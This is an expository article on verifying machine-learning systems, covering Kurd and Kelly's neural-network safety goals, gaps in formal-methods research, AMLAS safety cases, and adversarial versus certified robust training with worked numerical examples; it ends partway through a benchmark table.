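# Verification goals for machine learning systems beyond robust training

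## What it means to verify a machine learning system

To verify a machine learning system is to try to show that software with a learned component does what it must and avoids what it must not do, by proof where possible and by other evidence elsewhere. Interest grew as manufacturers began to consider such software for cars, aircraft and medical devices, where ordinary software already has to meet strict demands for evidence. In 2003 Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly set the top goal (G1) of showing that a neural network is acceptably safe for such a use, and divided it into four narrower goals (G2 to G5). Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, found that most proof methods for neural networks served only G4, tolerance of disturbed inputs, and G5, absence of hazardous outputs. Methods for the training phase dealt only with robust training, which keeps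 a model's error low under the worst small change to each training input. They knew of no work on broader goals for training.

### From data to a trained network

In machine learning, developers supply examples from which a training algorithm derives the rules, instead of writing the rules themselves as they do in ordinary software. The machine learning pipeline has three phases. During data preparation, developers collect examples, clean them and usually label each with the right answer, such as a frame around every pedestrian in a street photograph. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs on those examples are close to the right answers. At deployment, developers build the trained model into a product, where it receives inputs that nobody has labelled.

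Most verification research concerns one kind of model, the neural network. Once training is over, a network is a function with fixed weights: numbers go in, the network multiplies and adds them, and numbers come out. A small network that Urban, in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, wrote out as lines of a program takes two inputs, here called *a* and *b*. Its first layer consists of two neurons:

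*h₁* = max(0, −0.31*a* + 0.99*b* − 0.63)

*h₂* = max(0, −1.25*a* − 0.64*b* + 1.88)

Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. This last step is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the two sums are 0.05 and −0.01, so the layer outputs 0.05 and 0. The next layer does the same to those numbers with its own weights; its first neuron computes *k* = max(0, 0.40*h₁* + 1.21*h₂*). An image classifier works the same way with thousands of neurons or more, and its last layer gives a score for each possible answer.

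### Testing and proof

Testing a system means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Formal verification proves mathematically that the system meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers. Even in a toy problem, where a network reads images of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs, and a test set of 10,000 images covers almost none of them. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues say that testing is necessary but not sufficient for ordinary software. They take the same view of accuracy scores in machine learning, which measure performance without proving safety.

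A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what a component must or must not do. For a network, it usually consists of a precondition, which sets the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which sets what must be true of the outputs. For the small network above, a specification could be that *k* never exceeds 2.3 if *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses "verification" to mean checking that a component meets its specification, so proving this would verify the network. Validation is the separate check that the system is fit for its purpose. If 2.3 is the wrong limit, the system is unfit even though the proof is correct.

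Verification methods differ in the mistakes they can make. A *sound* method never declares a false property true, so when a sound tool reports that *k* stays within 2.3, the report is correct. A *complete* method can prove every true property, given enough time, so if *k* does stay within 2.3, a complete tool will eventually confirm it. A method can have either quality without the other. Suppose a tool searches for a harmful input and reports "safe" whenever it finds none. The lecture slides *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* call this search complete but unsound, because it accepts every safe network but also unsafe ones whose faults it missed.

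Urban and Miné require every formal method to be sound. Rice's theorem rules out an automatic tool that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether the program is correct. Some sound tools therefore need human help, some accept only certain programs, and others are incomplete. Networks built from ReLU layers are a restricted enough class that sound and complete tools exist for them. In 2021 those tools generally took several hours on networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, while sound but incomplete tools took at most a few minutes on networks with thousands.

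Incomplete tools often gain their speed through *over-approximation*, which means computing a set that contains every behaviour that can occur and possibly some that cannot. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation*, illustrates this with a shopping bill. Four items cost $75.60 in total, but a shopper who rounds each price up to the next ten dollars gets an estimate of $90. The method is sound because rounding up never underestimates the total, so anyone with $90 can be sure of having enough. A shopper with $80 would get a false alarm, because the estimate exceeds the budget even though the actual total does not.

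The same thing happens in the small network. With *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, *h₁* ranges from 0 to 0.36 and *h₂* from 0 to 1.88. A tool that tracks only these two ranges combines both maxima, so its upper limit for *k* is 0.40 × 0.36 + 1.21 × 1.88, or about 2.42. But *h₁* peaks when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, while *h₂* peaks when both are 0, so the true maximum of *k* is lower, about 2.27. The tool can prove that *k* stays below 2.5 but not that it stays below 2.3, though both statements are true. An engineer who gets this alarm must use a more precise method or find another way to check whether the alarm is real.

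### Hazards and the safety case

A limit on *k* matters only if exceeding it could contribute to harm. In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a condition of a system in which a harmful accident can happen. The textbook chapter *Safety* (2024) gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast on a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot may hit nobody, but a crash is possible. This hazard could arise because the detection model misses a person, the speed controller has a bug, or the brakes fail. Engineers therefore look for hazards in the whole system and its surroundings first, then work back to what each component must not do. If nobody can trace a specification for the detection model to a hazard, proving that the model meets it may be easy but of little use.

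The results of this work go into a *safety case*. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance for its equipment projects, defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The restriction to one application and one environment is essential because trials of the robot on a dry campus path are weak evidence about the same robot on an icy high street. "Safe" here means acceptably safe, since some risk nearly always remains.

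Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A simple diagram for the robot could have three rectangles, the symbol for a *goal*, each containing a claim. The top claim is "The robot is acceptably safe to operate on campus paths", and the two below it are "The robot never exceeds 6 km/h" and "The robot stops for pedestrians in its way".

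A parallelogram between the upper box and the lower ones gives the *strategy*, the reason the lower claims are enough to establish the upper one. Here it might read "Argument over all identified hazards". A round-ended shape beside the top goal gives the *context*: which paths, at what hours, in what weather. A circle under each lower goal refers to the *evidence*, which the standard calls a "solution". For the speed limit, this could be a formal proof about the speed controller, and for the pedestrians, a record of field trials. Solid-headed arrows run from each claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows link a claim to its context.

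The evidence in the two circles is not equally strong, though the diagram draws both the same way. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* ranks arguments from formal proof or repeatable measurement first, then arguments from statistics, then independent review, and last indirect support such as staff competence. The diagram adds no evidence, and SCSC stresses that using GSN does not establish that the argument is true. In the robot example, the diagram would look just as tidy if the engineers had forgotten that the robot might block a wheelchair user on a narrow path.

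### Why methods for ordinary software do not carry over

Aircraft software illustrates thorough verification. It must comply with the international standard DO-178, and the tests and reviews traditionally used to show compliance account for more than half the cost of developing the software. In the 2010s, the revision DO-178C allowed sound formal methods to replace part of this work. Urban and Miné describe tools that the industry uses or is considering, each with a narrow task.

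| Tool | What it works on | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Frama-C | Individual functions in the C language | Proving that a function does what its written contract requires |
| Astrée | A whole C program, up to a few million lines | Proving the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and invalid memory access |
| Fluctuat | C libraries of control programs | Assessing the accuracy of calculations with rounded numbers |
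| aiT and StackAnalyzer | The compiled program | Showing that the program stays within its allotted time and memory |
| CompCert | The translation from C into machine code | Ensuring that the compiled program behaves as the source code does |

No tool in the table is sufficient alone. Frama-C's proofs assume that the program contains no invalid pointers or overflows. CompCert's guarantee does not cover source code whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined. Astrée rules out both problems by analysing the whole program. CompCert then ensures that the results about the source code also apply to the machine code that runs on the aircraft. The combination works because one tool establishes what another assumes, and because someone could write a contract stating what each function is for.

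Now suppose that the program runs a neural network that detects pedestrians. The tools can still show that the multiplications in the C code do not overflow and that the calculation finishes in time. But the code only multiplies and adds, so these results would be the same for a network that detects no pedestrians. What the network recognises depends on its weights, and the code does not specify what it should recognise. According to the National Academies, the training data specify how a learned component should behave, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that an input between known examples should get an answer between theirs.

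Writing a better specification by hand is hard because nobody knows how to state in terms of pixels that a picture contains a car. It is much easier to require that a small change to a picture not change the answer, and *Safety* suggests this may be why robustness has attracted so much research. But how easy a property is to state doesn't determine how important it is for safety.

Training causes a further difficulty because it is highly non-deterministic. It commonly starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce two different networks. But developers of critical software have to show a predictable process in which they can trace each part of the program back to a requirement. A proof about one trained network does not extend to the network that the next run produces, so verification has to start again after retraining. Dolcetti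 and colleagues point out that a model needs to be verified only once as long as it stays the same.

Instead of a proof, developers usually report accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples they kept out of training. This accuracy supports a statistical claim. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images drawn at random, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 0.03 per cent. The conclusion holds only for images from the same source as the test set. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that are trained on data from a university hospital and then used at hospitals with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Conditions that were rare in the training data may be common there. The error rate then rises, and developers cannot detect the increase from the original test score.

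## Setting the goals and finding which lack research

In 2003, test accuracy was already the usual argument for neural networks. Kurd and Kelly objected in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that it was not a safety argument. Companies used networks in medicine, industrial control and defence, but in safety-critical work they let networks only give advice, because nobody had made a convincing safety argument for anything more. Researchers had concentrated on improving performance. Some combined several networks built by different methods, which improved test scores, but nobody could work out what function each network performed. Kurd and Kelly wanted to define the minimum behaviour that developers must establish, by analysis as well as testing, before a network takes on a critical role.

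### The goals and the notes that define them

Kurd and Kelly drew their criteria in GSN. The top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. The strategy, S1, is to argue over key safety criteria, which are the four goals below it:

- G2: the network has correctly learned the mapping from inputs to outputs.
- G3: its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable.
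- G4: it tolerates faults in its inputs.
- G5: it does not create hazardous outputs.

Each of the four goals has a diamond beneath it, the GSN symbol for a goal that still needs an argument and evidence. Kurd and Kelly suggested possible arguments and evidence but left the detailed analysis to later work.

Seven context notes specify what the goals mean. C1 requires developers to define the kind of network they are arguing about. Kurd and Kelly explain that C2 limits networks to jobs where conventional software cannot offer the same advantages. C3 defines "acceptably safe" as satisfying the criteria. G1 therefore follows from G2 to G5 by definition, and nothing in the diagram would show that a criterion was missing. Kurd and Kelly did call the criteria preliminary.

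The other four notes specify what an engineer has to prove. Under C4, the network may satisfy the target function only in part. C5 extends the argument to known and unknown inputs. C6 defines a fault as an input outside the specified input set, and C7 defines a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function.

### What could support each goal

The target function is the mapping that the developers want. For a pedestrian detector, it would pair every possible street image with the right frames. Nobody can write down the whole function, so under C4, a network may perform only part of it. Kurd and Kelly thought this more realistic, provided developers can identify and mitigate all the hazards of that part. A delivery robot's detector might cover only daylight scenes if the robot stays indoors at night.

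To argue for G2, Kurd and Kelly favoured *decompositional* methods, which examine individual neurons and weights to extract what the network does. These methods need each parameter to have a meaning that someone can describe. An ordinary network's function is spread across all its weights, so they suggested modular designs in which different parts do different jobs. The alternative is a *pedagogical* method such as sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs and records how the outputs change. It treats the network as a black box, and they judged that it would not be enough for G2.

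G3 is about learning. "Observable behaviour" means the output the network gives for each input, so two training runs that end with different weights could both meet the goal. "Predictable" means that the behaviour follows from the examples the network learned. "Repeatable" means that further learning never makes a previously valid answer invalid. If developers retrain the robot's detector on snow scenes and it stops recognising people in wheelchairs, the new version violates G3 even if it scores higher on average.

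Kurd and Kelly had in mind an argument that learning always stays within a set of behavioural constraints, which developers derive from hazard analysis. They also mentioned the simpler option of letting the network learn during development but not once it is in use, so that no later change can invalidate the argument. But if a network's main advantage is that it adapts to a changing environment, freezing it may remove the reason for using it.

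For G4, an image from a camera with mud on its lens could be a fault if the specified set contains only clear images. Kurd and Kelly also assumed that the training data might include examples that do not represent the target function, such as mislabelled photographs, so the goal applies during training as well as in use. The network must either detect and suppress these inputs or keep both its output and its weights in a safe state. One possible solution was a *gating network*, which receives data only from a validated area of the input space. Kurd and Kelly made G4 optional because some applications may not need it.

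G5 requires safe outputs regardless of the integrity of the input. Kurd and Kelly proposed fixed bounds on the output, an output monitor, or a *guarded network*, which receives all data while a monitor checks that its behaviour does not stray too far from expectations. How much of this is needed depends on which half of C7 applies. For example, if a network chooses the robot's speed and the specified set is 0 to 6 km/h, an output of 5 km/h with a pedestrian directly ahead is within the set but departs from the target function, which would be to stop. A simple limiter satisfies G5 if "hazardous" means outside the set, but G5 is about as hard to prove as G2 if it means any departure from the target function. Anyone who claims to meet G5 should therefore state which definition they used.

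All four goals concern the finished network's behaviour, so they call for *product-based* arguments. Arguments for ordinary software commonly relied on the process, showing that developers had carried out a standard set of activities. Kurd and Kelly expected safety cases for networks to combine the two. A careful process might prevent implementation faults, for example, but would not show what function the network had learned.

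### How the 2021 review matched methods to goals

Most of the methods that Urban and Miné reviewed were for G4 or G5. Pulina and Tacchella published the earliest of these, a method for G5, in 2010. It checked that a network's output always stayed within given safety bounds, and the network in its case study had a hidden layer of three neurons. Methods for G4 mostly prove *local robustness*, which means that a model's answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of one input.

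For the training phase, Urban and Miné gave G3 as their example of an unexplored goal beyond robust training. They wanted methods that could verify how a model's behaviour on a chosen range of inputs evolves during training. They also suggested working out constraints on training that would force the finished model to have a desired property. They assigned no group of methods to G2. The closest item on their list of future work is proving how far a network that approximates an exact reference model can deviate from that model in the worst case.

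Their mapping holds only for a narrow reading of G4. Urban and Miné describe the goal as robustness to disturbed inputs, and a local robustness proof covers small disturbances around one input. It might show that a photograph of a pedestrian gets the same answer when every pixel becomes up to two shades lighter or darker. An image from a covered lens differs from that photograph by far more than two shades, so the proof does not apply to it, but Kurd and Kelly wanted the network to detect and suppress this kind of input.

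Elsewhere in their review, Urban and Miné list as a research direction verifying a model under all circumstances, beyond the expected safe inputs, because malfunctioning sensors can send it unexpected data. SCSC has since stated a similar requirement in its safety objectives for autonomous systems, SCSC-153B: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." An earlier edition referred to training, test and verification data, but SCSC changed the wording to include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error instead of from a labelled data set.

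The narrow reading also leaves out faulty training examples. For these, the claim that only robust training existed was too strong even in 2021. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) presents Antidote, a tool for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. For a given test input, Antidote tries to prove that certain changes to the training set could not alter the learned tree's answer. Decision trees made this easier because the algorithms that learn them are typically deterministic. The proof is about training and does not involve disturbing the finished model's inputs. Urban and Miné's bibliography does not include the paper. Antidote does not prove that a model keeps its valid answers as it goes on learning, which G3 requires.

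The match for G5 needs a smaller correction. In the standard form that Urban and Miné give, a safety property sets lower and upper limits on the inputs and requires a certain output for all inputs within them. Such a property meets Kurd and Kelly's demand for safe outputs regardless of the input only if the limits include every input the component could receive. For a camera image, this means every pixel at every possible value, which is a much larger set than the images close to one photograph.

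These sources also seem to number the goals differently. Urban's 2024 lecture slides, *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, list stability, safety and fairness as properties to verify, and appear to label stability as G3 and safety as G4. In the 2003 diagram these are G4 and G5. The slip may come from counting only the goals below G1, of which they are the third and fourth. Stability is among the most studied properties in the field, so a reader who relied on the slides would mistakenly think that G3 had plenty of research. The 2003 numbers, which Urban and Miné used in 2021, are the ones to keep.

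### Goals that a later process adds

Kurd and Kelly's goals start from a network that already has a specification and training data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a later work from the same university, covers more of the work around the network. It provides a process and a set of reusable argument patterns in GSN for building a learned component's safety case alongside the component itself. Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

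*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier account of the machine learning life cycle with four stages: data management, model training, model verification and deployment. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues add two stages before these, for a total of six. The added stages link the hazards of the whole system to the requirements on the machine learning component.

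In the first stage, scoping, developers establish what the component is for and which system it belongs to. This corresponds roughly to G1 and its context notes. The next stage, safety requirements, has no counterpart in the 2003 work. C6 and C7 refer to specified sets of inputs and outputs, but no goal requires anyone to justify those sets. If the robot's developers specify only daylight images but the robot also works after dark, the detector could meet G2 to G5 on paper while the robot remains unsafe.

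Data management is also a new goal. Kurd and Kelly mentioned the difficulty of choosing limited training and test sets that represent the desired function, but their diagram contains no claim about data. In AMLAS, developers have to make a separate argument for their data. This matters especially for G2, because a network can match its training examples closely and still learn the wrong function if the examples are unrepresentative.

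The model learning stage comes closest to G3 but covers only part of it. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS applies to offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled data before they release it. AMLAS does not cover components that keep learning in use, which Kurd and Kelly wanted to protect against forgetting.

Model verification covers G2, G4 and G5, though AMLAS divides it differently. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* notes that AMLAS safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. For the robot, a performance requirement could set how often the detector must recognise a person at 20 metres, and a robustness requirement could set the same rate in rain. AMLAS has no separate category for outputs that must never occur, which are the subject of G5.

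The last stage, deployment, adds the question of whether the component still works inside the complete system. A detector that passes every test on a workstation may run too slowly on the robot's computer. None of the 2003 goals covers this problem, because they all describe the network by itself.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector in an automatic emergency brake and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces, which gives an idea of the work involved. These additions make AMLAS a better checklist than the 2003 diagram for someone starting a project. But they do not supply methods of proof, so a project can complete every stage and still depend on test results where Kurd and Kelly wanted analysis.

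### How to judge whether a goal is unexplored

Urban and Miné qualified their statement about G3 with "to the best of our knowledge" but described no search procedure, so a reader cannot tell where they looked. A systematic review is easier to check because it lists its search terms and its reasons for rejecting papers. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) is one such review. It searched four digital libraries for original empirical studies from 2020 to June 2025, found 916 papers, and kept 46 after screening titles and abstracts. It sorted those 46 into eight categories.

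| Category | Studies | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation | 12 | Compute a set that contains every output the network can produce |
| SMT-based verification and abstraction/refinement | 11 | Write the network and a violation of the property as logical constraints, then search for a solution |
| Integer and mixed-integer programming | 4 | Do the same with linear constraints, some of them on whole numbers |
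| Model checking | 9 | Explore the states of a simplified model of the system |
| Runtime verification | 7 | Check the system against a formal property while it runs |
| Shielding | 1 | Correct a learning agent's unsafe actions before they take effect |
| Control barrier functions | 1 | Allow only actions that keep a safety score above a threshold |
| Risk verification | 1 | Estimate from many runs how severe rare violations could be |

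The top three categories, which mostly contain proofs about trained networks, account for 27 of the 46 studies. Newcomb and Ochoa concluded that all but two approaches apply formal methods after training, and identified closer integration with training as a research gap. This agrees with what Urban and Miné found five years earlier.

The review's summaries suggest that two is an undercount. They describe two studies by Adelt and colleagues, from 2021 and 2023, that also applied formal checks during training, but neither is among the exceptions. In a 2023 study, Guissouma and colleagues ran retrained models in a vehicle alongside the active one and replaced it only when a newer version did better on monitored safety properties. That study directly concerns later updates, and therefore G3, but the review lists it under runtime verification. Anyone looking for work on a goal has to read the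 summaries, because a category name describes the technique and may not indicate the purpose.

The 46 papers omit some relevant work because Newcomb and Ochoa, who were interested in safe rather than secure machine learning, excluded papers related to cybersecurity. Researchers usually present work on corrupted training data as security research. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) falls within the review's dates and concerns how developers train neural networks, but the exclusion would remove it because *data poisoning* means deliberate tampering with training data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) has the same framing, though it came out too late for the review.

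For a safety engineer, it often doesn't matter whether a change to the data was deliberate. A proof that no change to ten labels can alter a particular answer covers labels that an employee got wrong as well as labels that an attacker changed. Mohseni and colleagues note that engineering guidelines separate natural disturbances from deliberate ones, but they include defences against attackers in their survey of safety techniques. A search for work on G3 or G4 should include them too. However, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* describes proofs of robustness to training-time changes as "comparatively under-explored", so including security research narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

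Newcomb and Ochoa also filtered papers by wording, removing any that did not explicitly mention "formal verification" or "formal methods". Machine learning researchers often call a proof a "certificate" or a "provable guarantee", and a paper that used only those terms would have been removed whatever it proved. The search also required "testing" or "traditional verification", a restriction they acknowledge. They listed "static analysis" as a synonym for formal methods but left it out of the search string, although it is a common name for the kind of over-approximation that Urban works on.

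At Springer, also requiring titles to contain "formal", "temporal logic", "verification", "model checking" or "runtime" cut the results from 705 to 135. This condition would exclude *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, for example, because its title contains none of these terms.

Newcomb and Ochoa searched only IEEE Xplore, ACM, ScienceDirect and Springer. All the papers that Urban and Miné cite for certified training, the form of robust training that comes with a proof, appeared at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. None of the four publishers produces those conferences' proceedings, so a search of their libraries can easily miss such work. Newcomb and Ochoa also left out preprints, where new results in this field often appear first.

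One way to test how much a search misses is to check whether it found papers known to be relevant. Urban and Miné's bibliography contains four papers on neural network verification from the 2020 Computer Aided Verification conference, whose proceedings Springer publishes. Newcomb and Ochoa's selection includes only two studies from 2020, neither of them among these four. Three of the missing papers have "verification" in their titles, so the title condition does not explain their absence. The 46 studies are therefore a sample of the field. They are good evidence that most work concerns trained models, but they cannot show that nobody has worked on a particular goal.

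A search for gaps should start from the property instead of its usual name. For G3, the property could be that the updated version still gives an acceptable answer to every input on a given list that the old version handled acceptably. Work on this in other fields appears under "catastrophic forgetting" and "continual learning", with related work under "data poisoning" and "safe reinforcement learning". The next step is to check whether the search finds a few known papers and widen it if it misses any. Following the references in those papers, and the later papers that cite them, helps to find work that uses unfamiliar vocabulary. Mohseni and colleagues combined this with searches of conference proceedings and Google Scholar to collect about 300 papers.

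The result should then state which kind of gap remains: no work on the property, tests without proofs, proofs only for other kinds of model, or proofs only for networks far smaller than the one in question. The proof for decision trees, for example, shows that formal reasoning about a training algorithm is possible, but it does not help a developer who has to update a neural network. Each finding needs a date, since later methods have begun to address parts of G3.

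With these corrections, the position in 2021 was as follows. The last three rows are the goals that AMLAS adds.

| Goal | Pipeline phase | Status in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| G1: acceptable safety | All phases | No combination of formal methods covered the whole pipeline |
| G2: correct function | Training and trained model | No group of methods assigned; comparison with an exact reference model proposed as future work |
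| G3: predictable and repeatable learning | Training and later updates | Unexplored, as far as Urban and Miné knew |
| G4: small disturbances to inputs | Training and trained model | Robust training, and many proof methods for trained models |
| G4: inputs outside the specified set | Deployment | Proofs beyond the expected inputs still a research direction |
| G4: faulty training examples | Data preparation and training | Proofs for decision trees, which Urban and Miné did not cover |
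| G5: no hazardous outputs | Trained model | Many proof methods, usually for inputs within set limits |
| Justified safety requirements | Before data preparation | Guidance in AMLAS |
| Suitable data | Data preparation | Guidance in AMLAS; very few formal methods |
| Correct behaviour inside the complete system | Deployment | Guidance in AMLAS; most proofs covered the model alone |

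## What robust training shows and where it stops

Robust training grew out of work on deliberate attacks. Urban and Miné trace the problem to spam filters and credit Szegedy and colleagues with raising it for neural networks. An image classifier can recognise a pedestrian but miss the same pedestrian after a pixel change that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call an input altered in this way an *adversarial example*.

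### The objective

Training needs a *loss*, a number that is large when the network's answer is bad. A classifier's usual loss depends on how far the right answer's score lies above the others. With two possible answers, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−*m*))

where *m* is the *margin*, the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. A margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.05. A margin of −4, which is a clear mistake, gives 4.02. When the scores tie, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

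Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over the training examples. Robust training minimises the average of the largest loss that any allowed change to each example can cause. In the notation of Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, slightly simplified, the task is to choose weights *θ* that minimise

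average over (*x*, *y*) of max { *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) : |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i* }

Here *x* is a training input, *y* its label, *f* the network with weights *θ*, and *L* the loss. Each number in the altered input *x*′ may differ from the corresponding number in *x* by at most *ε*, the *radius*. For images, a radius of 8/255 lets each colour value of each pixel change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

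Finding the exact maximum inside the braces is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and training would have to recompute it for every example as the weights change. Developers therefore use an estimate. Adversarial training uses a lower bound on the maximum, and certified training uses an upper bound.

### Adversarial training and the lower bound

The usual method of searching for a bad change is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts at or near the training input, finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step that way. If the step leaves the allowed range, it moves the input back to the edge. After several steps, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input, then repeats the search for the next example.

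Robust training searches for allowed changes to an input that raise the network's loss. The loss it finds is only a lower bound on the largest loss an allowed change could cause, which may be much higher if the search misses the worst change. A developer can therefore claim that a particular search, with a stated number of steps, failed to change the network's answer on a stated share of test inputs, but this doesn't rule out an allowed change that would.

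The strength of an empirical robustness claim depends on how thorough the search for adversarial examples was. Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as widely accepted. When its developers tested published defences with it, nearly all were less robust than the original papers had reported.

A weak search during training can also produce a network that resists only that search. Fast forms of adversarial training take very few steps to save time, and sometimes the network's resistance to stronger attacks suddenly collapses, which researchers call *catastrophic overfitting*. This ruined half the runs of the best fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026). With an added guard, all four runs succeeded, and the networks, of a standard 18-layer design, withstood AutoAttack at a radius of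 8/255 on 50.45 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. As the paper's title indicates, the training loss does not reveal the failure, so evidence of robustness should come from a stronger attack than the one used in training.

### Certified training and the upper bound

Certified training computes a limit that the loss can't exceed. Urban's 2024 slides contain a network small enough to work through by hand. It is a different one from the network in the first section, but again has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1:

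*h₁* = *a* + *b* + 4

*h₂* = 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* + 3

*k₁* = 2*h₁* + 3*h₂*

*k₂* = *h₁* − *h₂*

*y₁* = *k₁* − *k₂* − 14

*y₂* = 0.5*k₁* − 1.5*k₂* − 8

The *h* and *k* neurons also replace negative results with zero, but their results are never negative here. The outputs *y₁* and *y₂* are the scores of two possible answers. Verification checks whether the first answer scores higher for every allowed input.

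The simplest method is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), the range tracking from the first section. A more precise method is to write each neuron as an expression in *a* and *b* and compute its range from that expression.

| Value | Plain interval | Expression in the inputs | Range of the expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h₁* | [4, 6] | *a* + *b* + 4 | [4, 6] |
| *h₂* | [3, 4] | 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* + 3 | [3, 4] |
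| *k₁* | [17, 24] | 3.5*a* + 3.5*b* + 17 | [17, 24] |
| *k₂* | [0, 3] | 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* + 1 | [1, 2] |
| *y₁* | [0, 10] | 3*a* + 3*b* + 2 | [2, 8] |
| *y₂* | [−4, 4] | *a* + *b* − 1 | [−1, 1] |

The plain intervals for the two outputs overlap, so they can't prove which output is larger. As in the earlier network, the method combines extremes that can't occur together. The minimum of 0 for *k₂* comes from pairing the lowest *h₁* with the highest *h₂*. The expressions avoid this and show that *y₁* is never below 2 and *y₂* is never above 1, so the network always chooses the first answer.

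The same network shows how the two bounds on the loss differ. Suppose the first answer is right and the training input is *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.75. The margin *y₁* − *y₂* equals 2*a* + 2*b* + 3. It is 5.5 at this input and has a minimum of 3, when *a* and *b* are both 0.

| Method | Smallest margin | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| No search, original input only | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| Search that reaches the true worst case | 3 | 0.05 |
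| Upper bound from the ranges of the expressions | 1 | 0.31 |
| Upper bound from plain intervals | −4 | 4.02 |

The right answer must have the highest score whenever the loss is below log 2, so an upper bound of 0.31 on the loss proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The search found a loss of 0.05, which is the exact maximum. But the search can't show that this is the maximum, so it can't rule out an allowed change that alters the answer.

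The expressions were exact only because no neuron switched to zero. The slides then add a layer in which *y₂*, which ranges from −1 to 1, passes through a ReLU. The new scores are 0.5*y₁* − 2*r* + 1 and *r*, where *r* = max(0, *y₂*). If a tool treats *r* as a separate unknown between 0 and 1, the first score ranges from 0 to 5 and overlaps with the second again. The DeepPoly method instead bounds *r* from above with a straight line, 0.5*y₂* + 0.5, which equals 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*. The first score is then at least 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* + 2, which is never below 2. Since *r* is at most 1, the proof succeeds.

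Training with plain intervals works better than training with more precise bounds, even though plain intervals are less accurate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the smoothness of the interval loss, which changes more gradually as the weights change and so helps the training algorithm. Training can also adapt the network to the method. A subtraction like the one in *k₂* makes the intervals wide, so training against the interval loss tends to discourage it. This makes the intervals more accurate, but it also gives the network fewer ways to fit the data, which lowers its ordinary accuracy.

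Since about 2020, the most successful methods have combined the two estimates. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − *α*) × adversarial loss + *α* × interval loss

where *α* lies between 0 and 1. The result can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so this combined loss is no longer a proven upper bound, though researchers still call the methods certified training. The proof comes afterwards, when a separate verifier checks the finished network one input at a time. De Palma allowed it up to 600 seconds per image.

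Even a true upper bound would cover only the training examples. A developer can claim a proof for a new input only after running a verifier on that input.

### Accuracy on standard benchmarks

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the radius alters the answer. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly and on which the attack fails. It can't be lower than certified accuracy, because no attack within the radius can succeed on an image that has a correct proof.

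In June 2026, Melis and colleagues reported the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network adversarially. It then trains a second network to match the teacher's scores on altered images, while an interval loss keeps the second network's robustness provable. De Palma's CC-Dist is similar but matches the teacher's internal values instead of its final scores. In the table, MNIST consists of handwritten digits, while TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 are reduced versions of a large photograph collection.

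| Images and radius | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
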